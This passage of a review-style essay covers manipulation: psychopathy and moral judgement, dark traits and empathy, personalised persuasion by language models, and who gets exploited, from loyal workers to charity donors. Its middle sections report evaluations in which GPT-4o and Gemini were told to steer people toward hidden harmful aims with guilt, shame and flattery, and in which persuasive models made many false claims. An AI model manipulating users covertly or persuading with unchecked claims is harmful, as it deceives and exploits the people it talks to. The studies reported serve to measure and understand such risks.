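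The title claims more than the experiment supports. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and in four of the dilemmas the psychopaths approved of the harmful act 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other men. The men were also asked "Would you X?", which is a question about what they would do, not whether it would be right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, by Tassy and colleagues (2013), separates these questions and found that psychopathic traits affected only the answers about choice. That supports the idea that psychopathic people know but don't care. It fits less well with Cima's results, because Cima asked about choice, so the groups should have differed.

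To check that the psychopaths weren't lying, Cima and colleagues also asked how important it is to keep a promise to a friend or not to steal. The three groups scored about the same. However, the respectable answers are easy to guess, so a liar would also have passed this test.

The best overall estimate comes from *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), which combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. It found a correlation of .14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the differences between people on these tasks. The correlation was .16 for dilemmas like the trolley cases and .10 for tests of how maturely people reason about moral problems, though the .10 could be due to chance. It was .18 in published studies and .03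 in unpublished ones. This gap just missed statistical significance, but it suggests that even .14 may be too high.

Whether unusual judgements are mistaken is also debatable. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to kill one person to save five as a sign of a deficit, yet many moral philosophers defend that choice. People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Someone might push the man off the footbridge because he wants to save five people or because he doesn't much mind killing one. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research that separates sensitivity to consequences from sensitivity to moral norms. People with more psychopathic traits consistently gave less weight to norms. In several studies they also gave less weight to consequences, though other studies did not find this. They don't seem to push the man because they care more than other people about saving the five.

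Some evidence does suggest a gap in psychopathic people's moral understanding. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything for the victim. When the researchers asked members of the public about causing others distress, psychopathic traits did affect their judgements. Marshall and colleagues also combined six studies of what people consider relevant to right and wrong, and found that those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −.26) and fairness (−.17). But people who say that suffering matters less to them may fully understand that it matters to other people.

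None of these experiments can decide between Brink and Smith. A prisoner who sorts moral wrongs correctly may be judging that they are wrong, or he may only be reporting what society thinks. Either way, most people with psychopathic traits seem to know roughly what others consider wrong, and that knowledge evidently doesn't stop many of them from doing it.

### Do manipulative people read minds better?

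If manipulators don't lack moral knowledge, they might have more insight than the rest of us. Psychologists have looked for this mainly in people who score high on *Machiavellianism*, a cynical and calculating willingness to use others. Paal and Bereczkei (2007) found no reliable connection between Machiavellianism and adults' ability to work out what others think and feel, though we might expect one.

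Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies of empathy in the general population, with 5,328 participants in all. They looked separately at cognitive and affective empathy, and found these average correlations with each trait:

| Trait | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machiavellianism | −.09 | −.29 |
| Narcissism | .06 (could be chance) | −.13 |
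| Psychopathy | −.23 | −.35 |

On average, people with more of these traits feel less for others, and nothing in the table suggests that Machiavellian or psychopathic people understand others better. But the results for cognitive empathy vary a lot. Nine of the ten studies of Machiavellianism found a negative correlation, while one from Serbia found a positive one of .13. For psychopathy, the correlations ranged from −.04 to −.57.

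Narcissism, which involves self-importance and a sense of entitlement, is a partial exception. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, a review of the same field, reports that more than half of the studies found a positive correlation between narcissism and cognitive empathy. It suggests that this is because narcissists need other people's approval and have to know how to get it. If this is right, some narcissists may be good at reading an audience, but the advantage is small.

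The averages come from 14 studies in which participants rated their own empathy, and as Shukla and Upadhyay acknowledge, such ratings may reflect how much people want to empathise more than how well they can. A Machiavellian man might describe himself as poor at seeing other people's points of view because he rarely tries. The correlation between psychopathy and low affective empathy is also partly a matter of definition, because psychopathy questionnaires measure callousness, among other things.

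Performance tests avoid the first problem. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies, with 7,463 participants, in which people had to work out what others were thinking or feeling. In one common test, they see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. People with more psychopathic traits did worse on these tasks. The link was stronger for the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy, which includes lying and manipulating people, than for impulsiveness and crime.

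So the people we would most expect to manipulate others tend to be slightly worse than average at reading minds. This fits McDowell's thought that those who don't care will miss things. The result could also arise because people who are poor at reading minds never learn to care, or because bored participants do badly on tests. And judging a stranger's state of mind from a photograph of their eyes is very different from understanding a brother's conscience, so the sister might do poorly with the photographs and still know exactly what would make him pack a bag.

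A few people may also be both unusually perceptive and unusually cold, which an average can obscure. Shukla and Upadhyay mention research that identified a group with dark traits and high empathy, whom psychologists call "dark empaths". They were less aggressive than people who had dark traits and little empathy. But manipulation often involves no open aggression, so this finding is weak evidence that dark empaths don't exploit other people's consciences.

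### Insight in good and bad hands

The evidence so far suggests that manipulative people differ from others in their lack of concern, not in having a better understanding. Understanding could still affect how much harm they do once they are willing to do it. In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, Côté and colleagues (2011) tested this with a narrower kind of insight, knowing how to manage emotions effectively. They predicted that it would help people pursue whatever goals they already had.

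In the first study, people who considered it important to be moral cooperated more in a social dilemma, where each person can gain at the group's expense. This link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. Bownds (2011), in *The Jekyll and Hyde of emotional intelligence*, summarises the second study, in which Machiavellian participants behaved more harmfully towards other people. Knowledge of managing emotions was again associated with a stronger link. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* gives humiliating coworkers as an example of how people might misuse such skills.

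These are correlations, so they don't establish that the knowledge caused either the kindness or the cruelty. Humiliating a colleague is also different from manipulating him through his sense of duty. But the results are what we should expect if insight doesn't by itself make people kinder or crueler, and they count against the hope that better understanding alone would make people treat each other better.

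Most manipulators are probably not cold people with unusual personalities. Song and colleagues cite estimates that between 1% and 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, but a far larger share of the people surveyed by Ok and colleagues admitted to having faked being harmed. Most of those who admitted it must have ordinary consciences. The sister may well have one too. She might cry at films, give to charity and love her father, and still have stopped caring, while she cancelled the carer, about what she was doing to her brother.

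## Does knowing a person's moral values make it easier to influence them?

The sister has had forty years to learn what her brother cares about. A stranger with the same aim would know at most what he could find out beforehand, for example that the brother values compassion more than loyalty. When researchers have given persuaders personal information about people they had never met, it has usually made little difference to how far the persuaders changed those people's minds.

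### What a fair test needs

To test whether knowing people's moral values makes them easier to influence, an experimenter has to vary that knowledge and keep everything else the same. Suppose Rick, the charity worker, asks two hundred strangers for money, and before half of the conversations, picked at random, he reads a page about the stranger's values. If he raises clearly more in those conversations, the page probably helped him. We couldn't learn this by comparing Rick with a colleague who knows less about the donors, because Rick might just be better at asking.

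The experimenter also needs to measure what people believe or do afterwards, not just whether they found Rick convincing. Some people should have a conversation about an unrelated topic instead, because people's answers can change a little even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

Rick is hard to study in such an experiment because he may try harder when he thinks he has an advantage. Partly for this reason, much of the recent evidence comes from *large language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher can give the same model the same instructions in thousands of conversations and add a personal profile to only some of them. The drawback is that chatbots differ from human persuaders, most obviously in how fast they write.

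This design tests only what the page adds to what Rick already knew. Before reading it, he knows that most people pity hungry children and dislike feeling selfish. If the page makes no difference, understanding people could still be useful to a persuader, because what everybody knows about people may already be enough.

### Arguing from the audience's values

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position in terms of moral values the audience already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it on American political disputes in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015). Conservatives became more favourable to universal health care when the argument for it stressed purity and the danger of disease, and liberals became more favourable to military spending when the argument stressed fairness. Their 2019 review, *Moral reframing*, describes the technique as an effective way to persuade people across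 political divides. Whether it is honest to argue from values one doesn't share is a separate question.

To do this, a writer only needs to know that American conservatives, on average, care more about purity than liberals do, which anyone could learn from a textbook. The results therefore suggest that it helps to know a group's values, but they don't show whether it helps to know the values of a particular conservative, who may care about purity much less than her neighbours do.

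Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested moral reframing on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and it did badly. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a set position before and after. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to reframe the issue morally, tell stories, supply facts and evidence, or imitate *deep canvassing*, in which canvassers listen without judging and swap personal experiences with voters.

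The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving people 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for the simplest instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing both did significantly worse than the simplest instruction.

This doesn't contradict Feinberg and Willer, who compared arguments from values that suited the audience with arguments from values that didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues compared moral reframing with whatever the model would otherwise have done, which often meant giving facts. An argument that suits the audience's values could be more persuasive than one that doesn't, yet less persuasive than a list of facts. The models may also have guessed people's values badly, or devoted so many words to values that they included little evidence.

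*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later set of experiments, found that human persuaders did no better when they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than when they relied mainly on facts. The persuaders included champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and in 71% of their conversations they reported relying more on these approaches than on facts. This is only weak evidence about values, because it depends on what persuaders said they had done and groups several approaches together.

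### Giving a stranger someone's moral profile

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, come closest to the experiment with Rick. They asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to pick an everyday question about something like money, health, work or relationships. The participants then answered questions about their personality, life goals, circumstances and moral values, including how much they cared about suffering, fairness, loyalty and authority. Afterwards, each participant discussed their chosen question with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

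In four of the six versions of the experiment, the researchers gave the model an aim and told it not to reveal it. Some aims were harmful, such as making the person emotionally dependent on the chatbot, or getting them to overwork, spend money or give away private information. Others were prosocial, such as encouraging the person to rest or seek support from friends. The researchers also suggested tactics, including guilt, shame, flattery and appeals to authority. In two of these four versions, they gave the model the person's profile and told it to use the profile to make its arguments more persuasive. In the other two, they told it to keep its replies generic.

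Before and after the conversation, people rated how strongly they believed a statement related to the hidden aim. The table gives the average change in points out of 100. Positive numbers mean that people moved toward the hidden aim.

| Hidden aim | Without the profile | With the profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 9.70 | 10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |

Giving the model a profile of a person's values made no significant difference to how much it influenced them, whether its aim was harmful or prosocial. With a harmful aim, the model moved people by about ten points with or without the profile. With a prosocial aim, it had almost no effect, probably because many people already agreed that they should rest or see their friends.

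However, a rough calculation from these averages and their spread suggests that, for the harmful aims, the profile's effect could have been anywhere from a loss of about four points to a gain of about five. A gain of five points would be half as much again as the model achieved without the profile, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful advantage.

The model was also instructed never to mention a trait or preference unless the person had brought it up in the conversation, so it couldn't use the profile quite as a friend would. It could choose arguments that would appeal to someone who cares about fairness, but it couldn't say "I know how much you hate unfairness". It still seems to have tailored its replies. Two people read a small sample of the conversations and rated how personalised they were, giving an average of 3.83 out of 5 when the model had a profile and 2.00 when it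 didn't.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether knowing people's values helps to predict how they will respond. They gave four language models the transcripts and asked them to estimate how far each person's belief had moved. Without the profile of the person's values, the correlations between the estimated and actual changes ranged from .38 to .46. With it, one model's correlation rose from .38 to .42, and the others hardly changed. The profile may have added little because the conversations already contained the relevant information, since someone who talks for ten minutes about whether to leave a job usually reveals what they feel guilty about.

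### Why some studies find that personal data helps

Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger 2025 experiments give a more precise estimate. They tested three ways of using personal information. They gave some models information about how strongly the person initially agreed with the position and the person's stated reasons. They trained others on conversations labelled with these details and nine facts such as age, gender and political party. They also used the same information to train a program to pick the reply it predicted would persuade that person most.

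On average, these methods added 0.43 points to the change in people's opinions, and none of them ever added more than one point. The sample was so large that Hackenburg and colleagues could be fairly sure the average gain was real but small, between 0.22 and 0.64 points. But the personal data they used didn't include a direct measure of moral values. Some participants must have mentioned their values when they gave their reasons, for example by writing that a tax was unfair, but others may not have. Shen and colleagues did test a moral profile, but on a fairly small sample, and nobody has yet tested one on a sample as large as Hackenburg's.

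Personal data seemed to help persuaders more in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. People debated controversial issues online with either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and some of their opponents received basic facts about them, such as age and politics. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had these facts, but not clearly so without them.

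The comparison with human opponents doesn't show that the facts made the difference, because an advantage that is clear in one condition and unclear in another may be about the same size in both. Measuring what the facts added requires comparing GPT-4 with them directly to GPT-4 without them. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models in this way, with far more people. The facts that Salvi's debaters received also did not include anyone's moral values, so GPT-4 could at most have guessed these from someone's age or party.

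Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that Sandra Matz and her colleagues also found an advantage in 2024, when messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. These were short advertisements, which may explain the difference. An advertisement has only one chance to say something that matters to the reader, whereas a chatbot can ask what does. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had mixed results in 2024 when they tailored short political messages. Perhaps knowing someone's personality helps more with selling a phone than with changing an opinion about sanctions.

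Researchers also mean different things by "personalised". For one it means knowing that a woman is 45 and votes Conservative, for another that she is outgoing, and for a third that she cares more about loyalty than fairness. Only the third kind of information is about her moral values, and researchers have tested it least.

### What persuades people instead

Knowing people's values adds little, and much of the persuasion seems to come from the amount of information the persuader supplies. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations and found that instructions that produced more claims also tended to persuade more people. Each extra claim was associated with an average of 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, two more claims would add more persuasion than all the personal data, but this is a correlation, and persuasive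 conversations may differ in other ways.

Knowledge of people in general also made some models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.32 points for the openly available models that the researchers had trained themselves, about five times the average gain from personal data. It added only 0.63 points for commercial models, perhaps because their makers had already trained them well or because their possible replies were too much alike. The program had learned what works on most people and didn't need to understand why it works.

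The 2026 experiments provide better evidence about the effect of information because they varied how much of it the chatbot could give. Hackenburg and colleagues first compared language models with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters changed people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a nonpolitical chat did, and the models changed them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

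The researchers then made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models did no better than the debaters, who by then had spent eight hours studying how the models had beaten them. This is strong evidence that the models' advantage came from writing more and faster, but weaker evidence that it came from the facts themselves, since the restrictions also made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less. However, people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell almost twice as far.

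These experiments concern opinions about government policy, where facts matter a lot. Facts might matter less when people are deciding whether to give something up for someone else. So the researchers ran another experiment, in which 2,888 people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, and others with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

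Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked with a professional canvasser gave 6.6p more, and those who talked with the model gave 21.3p more. Each canvasser had held thousands of fundraising conversations. The researchers had told the model to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, not to appeal to the donor's particular values. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation.

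It isn't clear why the model raised so much more than the canvassers. Donors rated it higher on all seven persuasive strategies they were asked about, including making them feel they would regret not giving and presenting giving as part of who they are. Both appeal to moral motives. But people who had just given away their bonus may have rated their partner highly on everything, so the ratings don't show which strategies worked, or even which ones the model used. Unlike the experiments on opinions, this one didn't slow the model down to see whether its advantage would disappear.

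A fundraiser for Save the Children hardly needs to know a donor's particular values, because nearly everyone cares about children in danger. The beggar with the false bandage can also rely on a common sympathy for injured people. Detailed knowledge should help more when people's values differ. It might help a fundraiser decide whether to ask someone to support a hospice, a regiment or a donkey sanctuary.

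### Guilt that people notice

Knowing someone's moral values should be most useful for making them feel guilty, but people often notice guilt appeals and may then resist them. In *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of earlier experiments and found that more explicit guilt appeals made people feel guiltier but persuaded them less.

One explanation is *reactance*, psychologists' term for the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting our freedom to choose. If the sister says outright that a decent son would do the nights, her brother may feel guilty but also want to refuse, just to show that he can. He may also get angry and think about her motives instead of their father. A milder appeal motivates him less through guilt but also gives him less reason to resist.

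Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, studied guilt appeals and other manipulative tactics. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. For one group, the researchers told the model to push people towards a particular choice using manipulative tactics. For a second group, they gave the model the same kind of aim but didn't suggest these tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

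In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to use such tactics, and 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions of the model changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but neither version did significantly better than the other. However, the version told to manipulate more often strengthened people's existing views about investments and reversed their views about supplements. Deceit may partly explain this, since only the other version was told to avoid it.

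People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model urged when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked other people or made users doubt their surroundings. We shouldn't read too much into these correlations, because the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also checked many correlations without adjusting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

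The participants also had no relationship with the chatbot. If a program tells a man that his family will be disappointed in him, he can close the chat, but the brother will still see his sister at Christmas, and her disappointment is real. People who recognise a guilt trip, as in Barnhill's examples, are probably much more likely to give in anyway when they love or depend on the person trying to make them feel guilty.

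Knowing someone well may also help a manipulator avoid the resistance that explicit appeals provoke. Iago took care that Cassio didn't feel too guilty. The sister may know that her brother gets stubborn if anyone calls him selfish but can't bear to hear that their father "didn't want to bother you". The experiments haven't tested this kind of knowledge, because Gemini had no information about what made each person feel guilty or how much guilt each would put up with before losing their temper.

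Even general knowledge of what influences people may not apply everywhere. Akbulut and colleagues made 24 comparisons between the results from India and those from Britain and the United States, and 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or spend money in the conversations about policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less.

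### From persuasion to manipulation

Most of these experiments measure how far someone's opinion moved or how much they gave, and neither measurement shows whether the persuader was honest. Someone who gives 20p to charity after hearing accurate facts about vaccines has been persuaded, but the experiment would record the same 20p if the facts were invented and the person had been manipulated.

The claims made in these conversations were often false. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When more of their partner's claims were false, people were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied. On Klenk's account, a persuader who makes many claims because they work, without caring whether they are true,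 is manipulating people. Doing this requires no knowledge of their values, only the ability to produce claims faster than anyone can check them.

The conversations with hidden aims are clearer cases of manipulation, because the model concealed a harmful purpose and had instructions to exploit guilt, fear and shame. It moved people by about ten points without using a profile of their values, so detailed knowledge of a person isn't necessary for manipulating what they believe. Shen and colleagues point out that they measured only stated beliefs, so we don't know how many people went on to overwork or spend money they would otherwise have kept.

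These experiments don't measure how much the sister gains from knowing her brother. A questionnaire might show that he cares a lot about suffering and less about authority, but it wouldn't show that he hates to think of himself as a bad son, or that he once promised their mother he would keep their father out of a home. The sister can also change his situation instead of his opinions, as she did when she cancelled the night carer, which no chatbot in these experiments could do.

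Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. The sister's case is hard to study because she knows her brother and he also trusts her, and either could explain why he listens. An experimenter could try to separate the two by asking one sibling to write down what would persuade the other, then giving the note to a stranger who tries to persuade them. If strangers with notes succeeded more often than strangers without them, the knowledge would have helped even without the trust.

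## Are conscientious people exploited more than others?

Knowing a stranger's values doesn't seem to make them much easier to persuade, but it could still help a manipulator decide whom to approach. For example, if the sister had a second brother who never worried about their father, she wouldn't bother calling him.

Popular books on manipulation say that manipulators look for people with strong consciences. In *In Sheep's Clothing* (1996), the psychologist George Simon lists "over-conscientiousness" among the traits that make people vulnerable. He means people who are harder on themselves than on anyone else, and who blame themselves when a manipulator puts them on the defensive. The psychologist Harriet Braiker warns in *Who's Pulling Your Strings?* (2004) that people who need approval and can't say no are also vulnerable.

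These claims rest mainly on clinical experience, which is a poor guide to who gets exploited most. Therapists meet people who have been manipulated and are unhappy about it, but not the conscientious people whom nobody tried to manipulate, or those who saw what was going on and refused. Braiker's warning is also really about fear of disapproval rather than conscience. People who agree to everything because they can't bear disapproval may have no strong views about right and wrong, and a conscientious person may put up with disapproval to refuse a request she thinks is wrong.

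How much someone loses to exploitation depends on how often people try to exploit them, how often they give in, and how much they lose each time. If managers ask a loyal clerk to work unpaid twice as often as they ask his colleagues, but he is half as likely to agree each time, he does no more unpaid work than they do. So we need to know both whether conscientious people are targeted more often and whether they are more likely to give in.

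### Whom managers ask to work for nothing

The best evidence about targeting concerns loyal employees. *Loyal workers are selectively and ironically targeted for exploitation* (2023), by Matthew Stanley, Christopher B. Neck and Christopher P. Neck, tested whether managers spare loyal workers, because companies want to keep them, or exploit them, because they seem ready to make sacrifices.

Stanley and colleagues counted it as exploitation to get someone to work extra hours for nothing, even if a manager only asks and the worker can refuse. They argue that managers control promotion, job security and, in the United States, often health insurance, so workers may not feel free to refuse. They also checked beforehand that people tended to regard the situations in their experiments as exploitation.

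According to Duke University's *Managers Exploit Loyal Workers Over Less Committed Colleagues*, nearly 1,400 managers read online about John, a fictional 29-year-old employee whose company was short of money, and said how willing they would be to give him extra hours and duties without extra pay. There were four experiments, each with between 211 and 510 managers (Hedrih, 2024, *Managers tend to target loyal workers for exploitation, study finds*).

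In the first experiment, some managers read that John was loyal, some that he was disloyal, and some read nothing about his loyalty. They were most willing to give unpaid work, especially overtime, to the loyal John. Reluctance to rely on a disloyal man can't fully explain this, because managers who read nothing about John's loyalty were also less willing to give him the work. Managers also expected the loyal John to be more willing to make personal sacrifices, and this expectation statistically explained at least part of the difference.

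The second experiment compared loyalty with honesty and fairness. Managers again singled out John for exploitation when he was described as loyal, but describing him as honest or fair made no difference. This counts against the idea that exploiters look for good people in general. An honest employee might refuse to falsify the accounts, and a fair one might ask why nobody else is staying late, so neither virtue suggests that he will work unpaid.

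Research on generous employees suggests that they are exploited more. *The dark side of generosity* (Stanley, Neck and Neck, 2023), a companion paper, found that managers also targeted employees known for being generous for exploitation. The managers tended to assume that these employees would have volunteered for the work given the chance.

People make a similar assumption about workers who love their jobs. Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation*, report seven studies and a meta-analysis in which people thought it more legitimate to give unpaid overtime or demeaning tasks to workers who seemed passionate about their work. People assumed that these workers would have volunteered, and that the work was its own reward. The effect was strongest among those who believed the world is basically just. Passion isn't a moral trait, but many nurses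 and teachers love their work partly because it helps people, so the same assumption may add to the pressures of care work.

A manager who thinks that John would be glad to help may not notice that he is taking advantage of him, so these managers don't much resemble the cold manipulators in Simon's book. The generosity experiments offer some support for this, because managers stopped singling out generous employees once the researchers asked them to judge whether the request was ethical. A calculating exploiter would already have known the answer, so the question shouldn't have changed his behavior. However, managers may also have guessed from the question what the researchers were looking for and given more respectable answers.

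### Does exploitation make people look virtuous?

In Stanley and colleagues' other two loyalty experiments, managers instead read that John had accepted or refused unpaid work, and then rated his character. They thought he was more loyal if he had accepted, but no more honest or fair. In the fourth experiment, managers who thought the work was more exploitative also thought John was more loyal for doing it. Kim and colleagues likewise found that people thought an exploited worker was more passionate than one who wasn't exploited.

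*Loyal workers are selectively and ironically targeted for exploitation* suggests that targeting loyal workers could create a vicious circle. A worker who agrees to stay late looks loyal, so his manager asks him again, and each time he agrees he looks more loyal. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the circle from separate experiments with different managers and did not follow any worker through it.

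The finding is also a reason to be cautious about clinical impressions. If people see someone as more loyal because he put up with exploitation, a therapist might see her patients as unusually conscientious partly because she knows what they put up with. Patients might describe themselves that way too, since "I was too conscientious" is a kinder explanation than "I was frightened of him" or "I wanted the money".

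The managers knew almost nothing about John except his reputation, so it probably influenced them more than it would in a real office where they had worked beside him for years. They also didn't have to face him the next morning or replace him if he resigned. But they may have understated how willing they were to exploit him, because people like to appear decent to researchers. The experiments are good evidence that a reputation for loyalty or generosity can attract unfair requests, but weak evidence about how often it does.

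### Wanting to give and disliking to refuse

When someone gives five dollars to a collector at the door, we can't tell from the money whether they wanted to help or just disliked saying no. If they just disliked saying no, the collector has got money out of them that they would rather have kept. To separate the two motives, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, warned some households that a collector was coming. People who want to give should try to be at home, or send a cheque if they can't be, while people who give only because they dislike refusing should avoid answering the door.

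In a slightly simplified version of their model, someone who opens the door chooses the gift *g* that makes this sum as large as possible:

u(W − g) + a·v(g) − s(g)

*W* is the money they have, and *u* is the value to them of what they keep. The middle term is their satisfaction from giving, where *a* measures how much they care about it. The last term, *s(g)*, is the discomfort of giving less than seems acceptable while the collector is standing there. It is greatest when they give nothing, shrinks as they give more, and reaches zero once the gift is large enough. It is also zero if they don't open the door, though they can still give by post.

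In 2008, researchers sent people to collect donations from 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, for either a local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box that residents could tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

About 41% of the households without a flyer opened the door. The share was 9% lower among those with a plain flyer and 23% lower among those whose flyer had the box. The plain flyer didn't reduce giving, perhaps because some people stayed in to give while others hid. But the flyer with the box reduced the share who gave by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Nearly all of this drop was in gifts of $10 or less. Larger gifts rose slightly, though this could have been chance.

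Dislike of refusing explains both why only one household out of 7,668 sent money instead and why only small gifts fell. If people had stayed away only to save time, more of them should have sent money, and if the flyers had made the charities look bad, larger gifts would probably have fallen too. The researchers estimated that saying no to the hospital's collector felt as bad as losing $3.75, and that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. On average, a visit for the hospital left a household worse off by the equivalent of $1.10 and raised only 24 cents after costs.

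These figures describe gifts to an unexpected visitor, and the same people may give happily to other charities. In a post for Oxford University Press (2012), the researchers conjecture that their results would extend to other high-pressure appeals, such as telephone drives and charity banquets, but less to letters. That seems reasonable, since people who ignore a letter don't have to witness anyone's disappointment.

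### Are people who avoid requests selfish?

Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) argue in *Avoiding the Ask* that people who hide from a charity collector do have a conscience to exploit. A perfectly selfish person would have no reason to hide, because he could walk past the collector and feel nothing, but someone who knows that a request will move her has a reason to avoid it.

Over four days in December 2009, researchers put Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both of the main doors of a supermarket near Boston. The ringers either just rang the bell or also made eye contact and said, "Please give today." With a ringer at one door, asking aloud raised the number of givers by 55% and the amount given by 69%. It also drove people away, as the number who went in or out through the ringer's door fell from 2,563 when she only rang to 1,728 when she asked aloud.

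Some of those who stayed away could probably have refused but would have felt guilty. Others may have known that, if asked, they would give more than they had decided they could afford. The experiment couldn't show how many people were in each group. Andreoni and colleagues think that the request stirs people's emotions and tempts them to abandon their plans. DellaVigna and colleagues instead model the request as social pressure that makes refusing unpleasant. If Andreoni's account is right, some givers act against their considered judgement, which is also how Noggle explains manipulative pressure. But asking for money for the poor is hardly manipulation in itself, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people who gave were happy to have done so.

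Traffic at the other main door barely changed, so the shoppers who avoided the ringer apparently used a third door around the corner, by the recycling area. Nobody was counting there because the researchers hadn't realised that shoppers could get in that way. They later returned for four days without any bell ringers and found no such differences between the matching time slots, which makes it unlikely that the choice of time slots explains the missing shoppers.

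A second experiment, in Alaska, found much less avoidance. Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues (2014), in *Fair Weather Avoidance*, had young men sell one-dollar pins outside a supermarket for a little-known kidney charity. On the three days of normal weather, the share of shoppers entering by the seller's door fell from 51.2% to 46.2%, so about one in ten of those who would have used it went elsewhere, compared with about one in three in Boston. On a fourth day, when it was 0°F, shoppers hardly avoided the seller at all. The two experiments differed in too many ways for us to say why their results differed, but in both, some people took a little trouble, though not much, to avoid a request.

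These experiments show that many people yield to requests they would rather not have faced, but they don't show that conscientious people yield more than others, because none of them measured anyone's conscience. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that three-quarters of the people they approached cared nothing for the two charities, so a dislike of refusing may have more to do with embarrassment than with duty. Avoidance also protects people only when it is easy. A shopper can use another door, but John can't avoid his manager without leaving his job, and the brother can't check a box to stop his sister from asking.

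### What kind of person falls for fraud?

If strong moral motives made people easy to exploit, we might expect fraud victims to be unusually honest, agreeable or prone to guilt. Few studies seem to have tested this directly. Kristy Holtfreter, Michael Reisig and Travis Pratt surveyed 922 adults in Florida for *Low Self-Control, Routine Activities, and Fraud Victimization* (2008). People who did more remote shopping, for example by telephone, were more likely to be targeted by fraudsters, and people with less self-control were more likely to become victims. Neither finding suggests that fraudsters succeed mainly with people who have a strong conscience, though the survey wasn't designed to measure conscience.

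Agreeable people, who tend to be warm and cooperative, have more money trouble than others. Sandra Matz and Joe Gladstone looked for the reason in *Nice Guys Finish Last* (2018), using surveys, bank records and insolvency figures. Agreeable people seemed to get into difficulty because they thought money less important, not because they bargained too softly. The link between agreeableness and money trouble was stronger among people on low incomes. So when agreeable people end up poorer, we can't assume that someone has taken advantage of them.

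Honesty can protect people from some frauds. In one kind of advance-fee fraud, a supposed official offers a stranger a share of a fortune that he needs to smuggle out of his country, then asks for money to cover the costs. A scrupulous person would refuse because they have no right to the money. The same person might donate to a fake appeal for earthquake victims that a greedy person would ignore. Moral traits may therefore affect which frauds people fall for more than whether they fall for any.

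### Trusting people and liars

Trusting people may not be especially gullible. In *Not Pollyannas* (2010), Nancy Carter and Mark Weber asked people which of two managers they would want to interview job candidates who might lie, and most preferred the suspicious manager. They also asked people how much they trusted others in general, then showed them videos of job interviews in which some of the candidates had lied. The more trusting people were better at telling who was lying.

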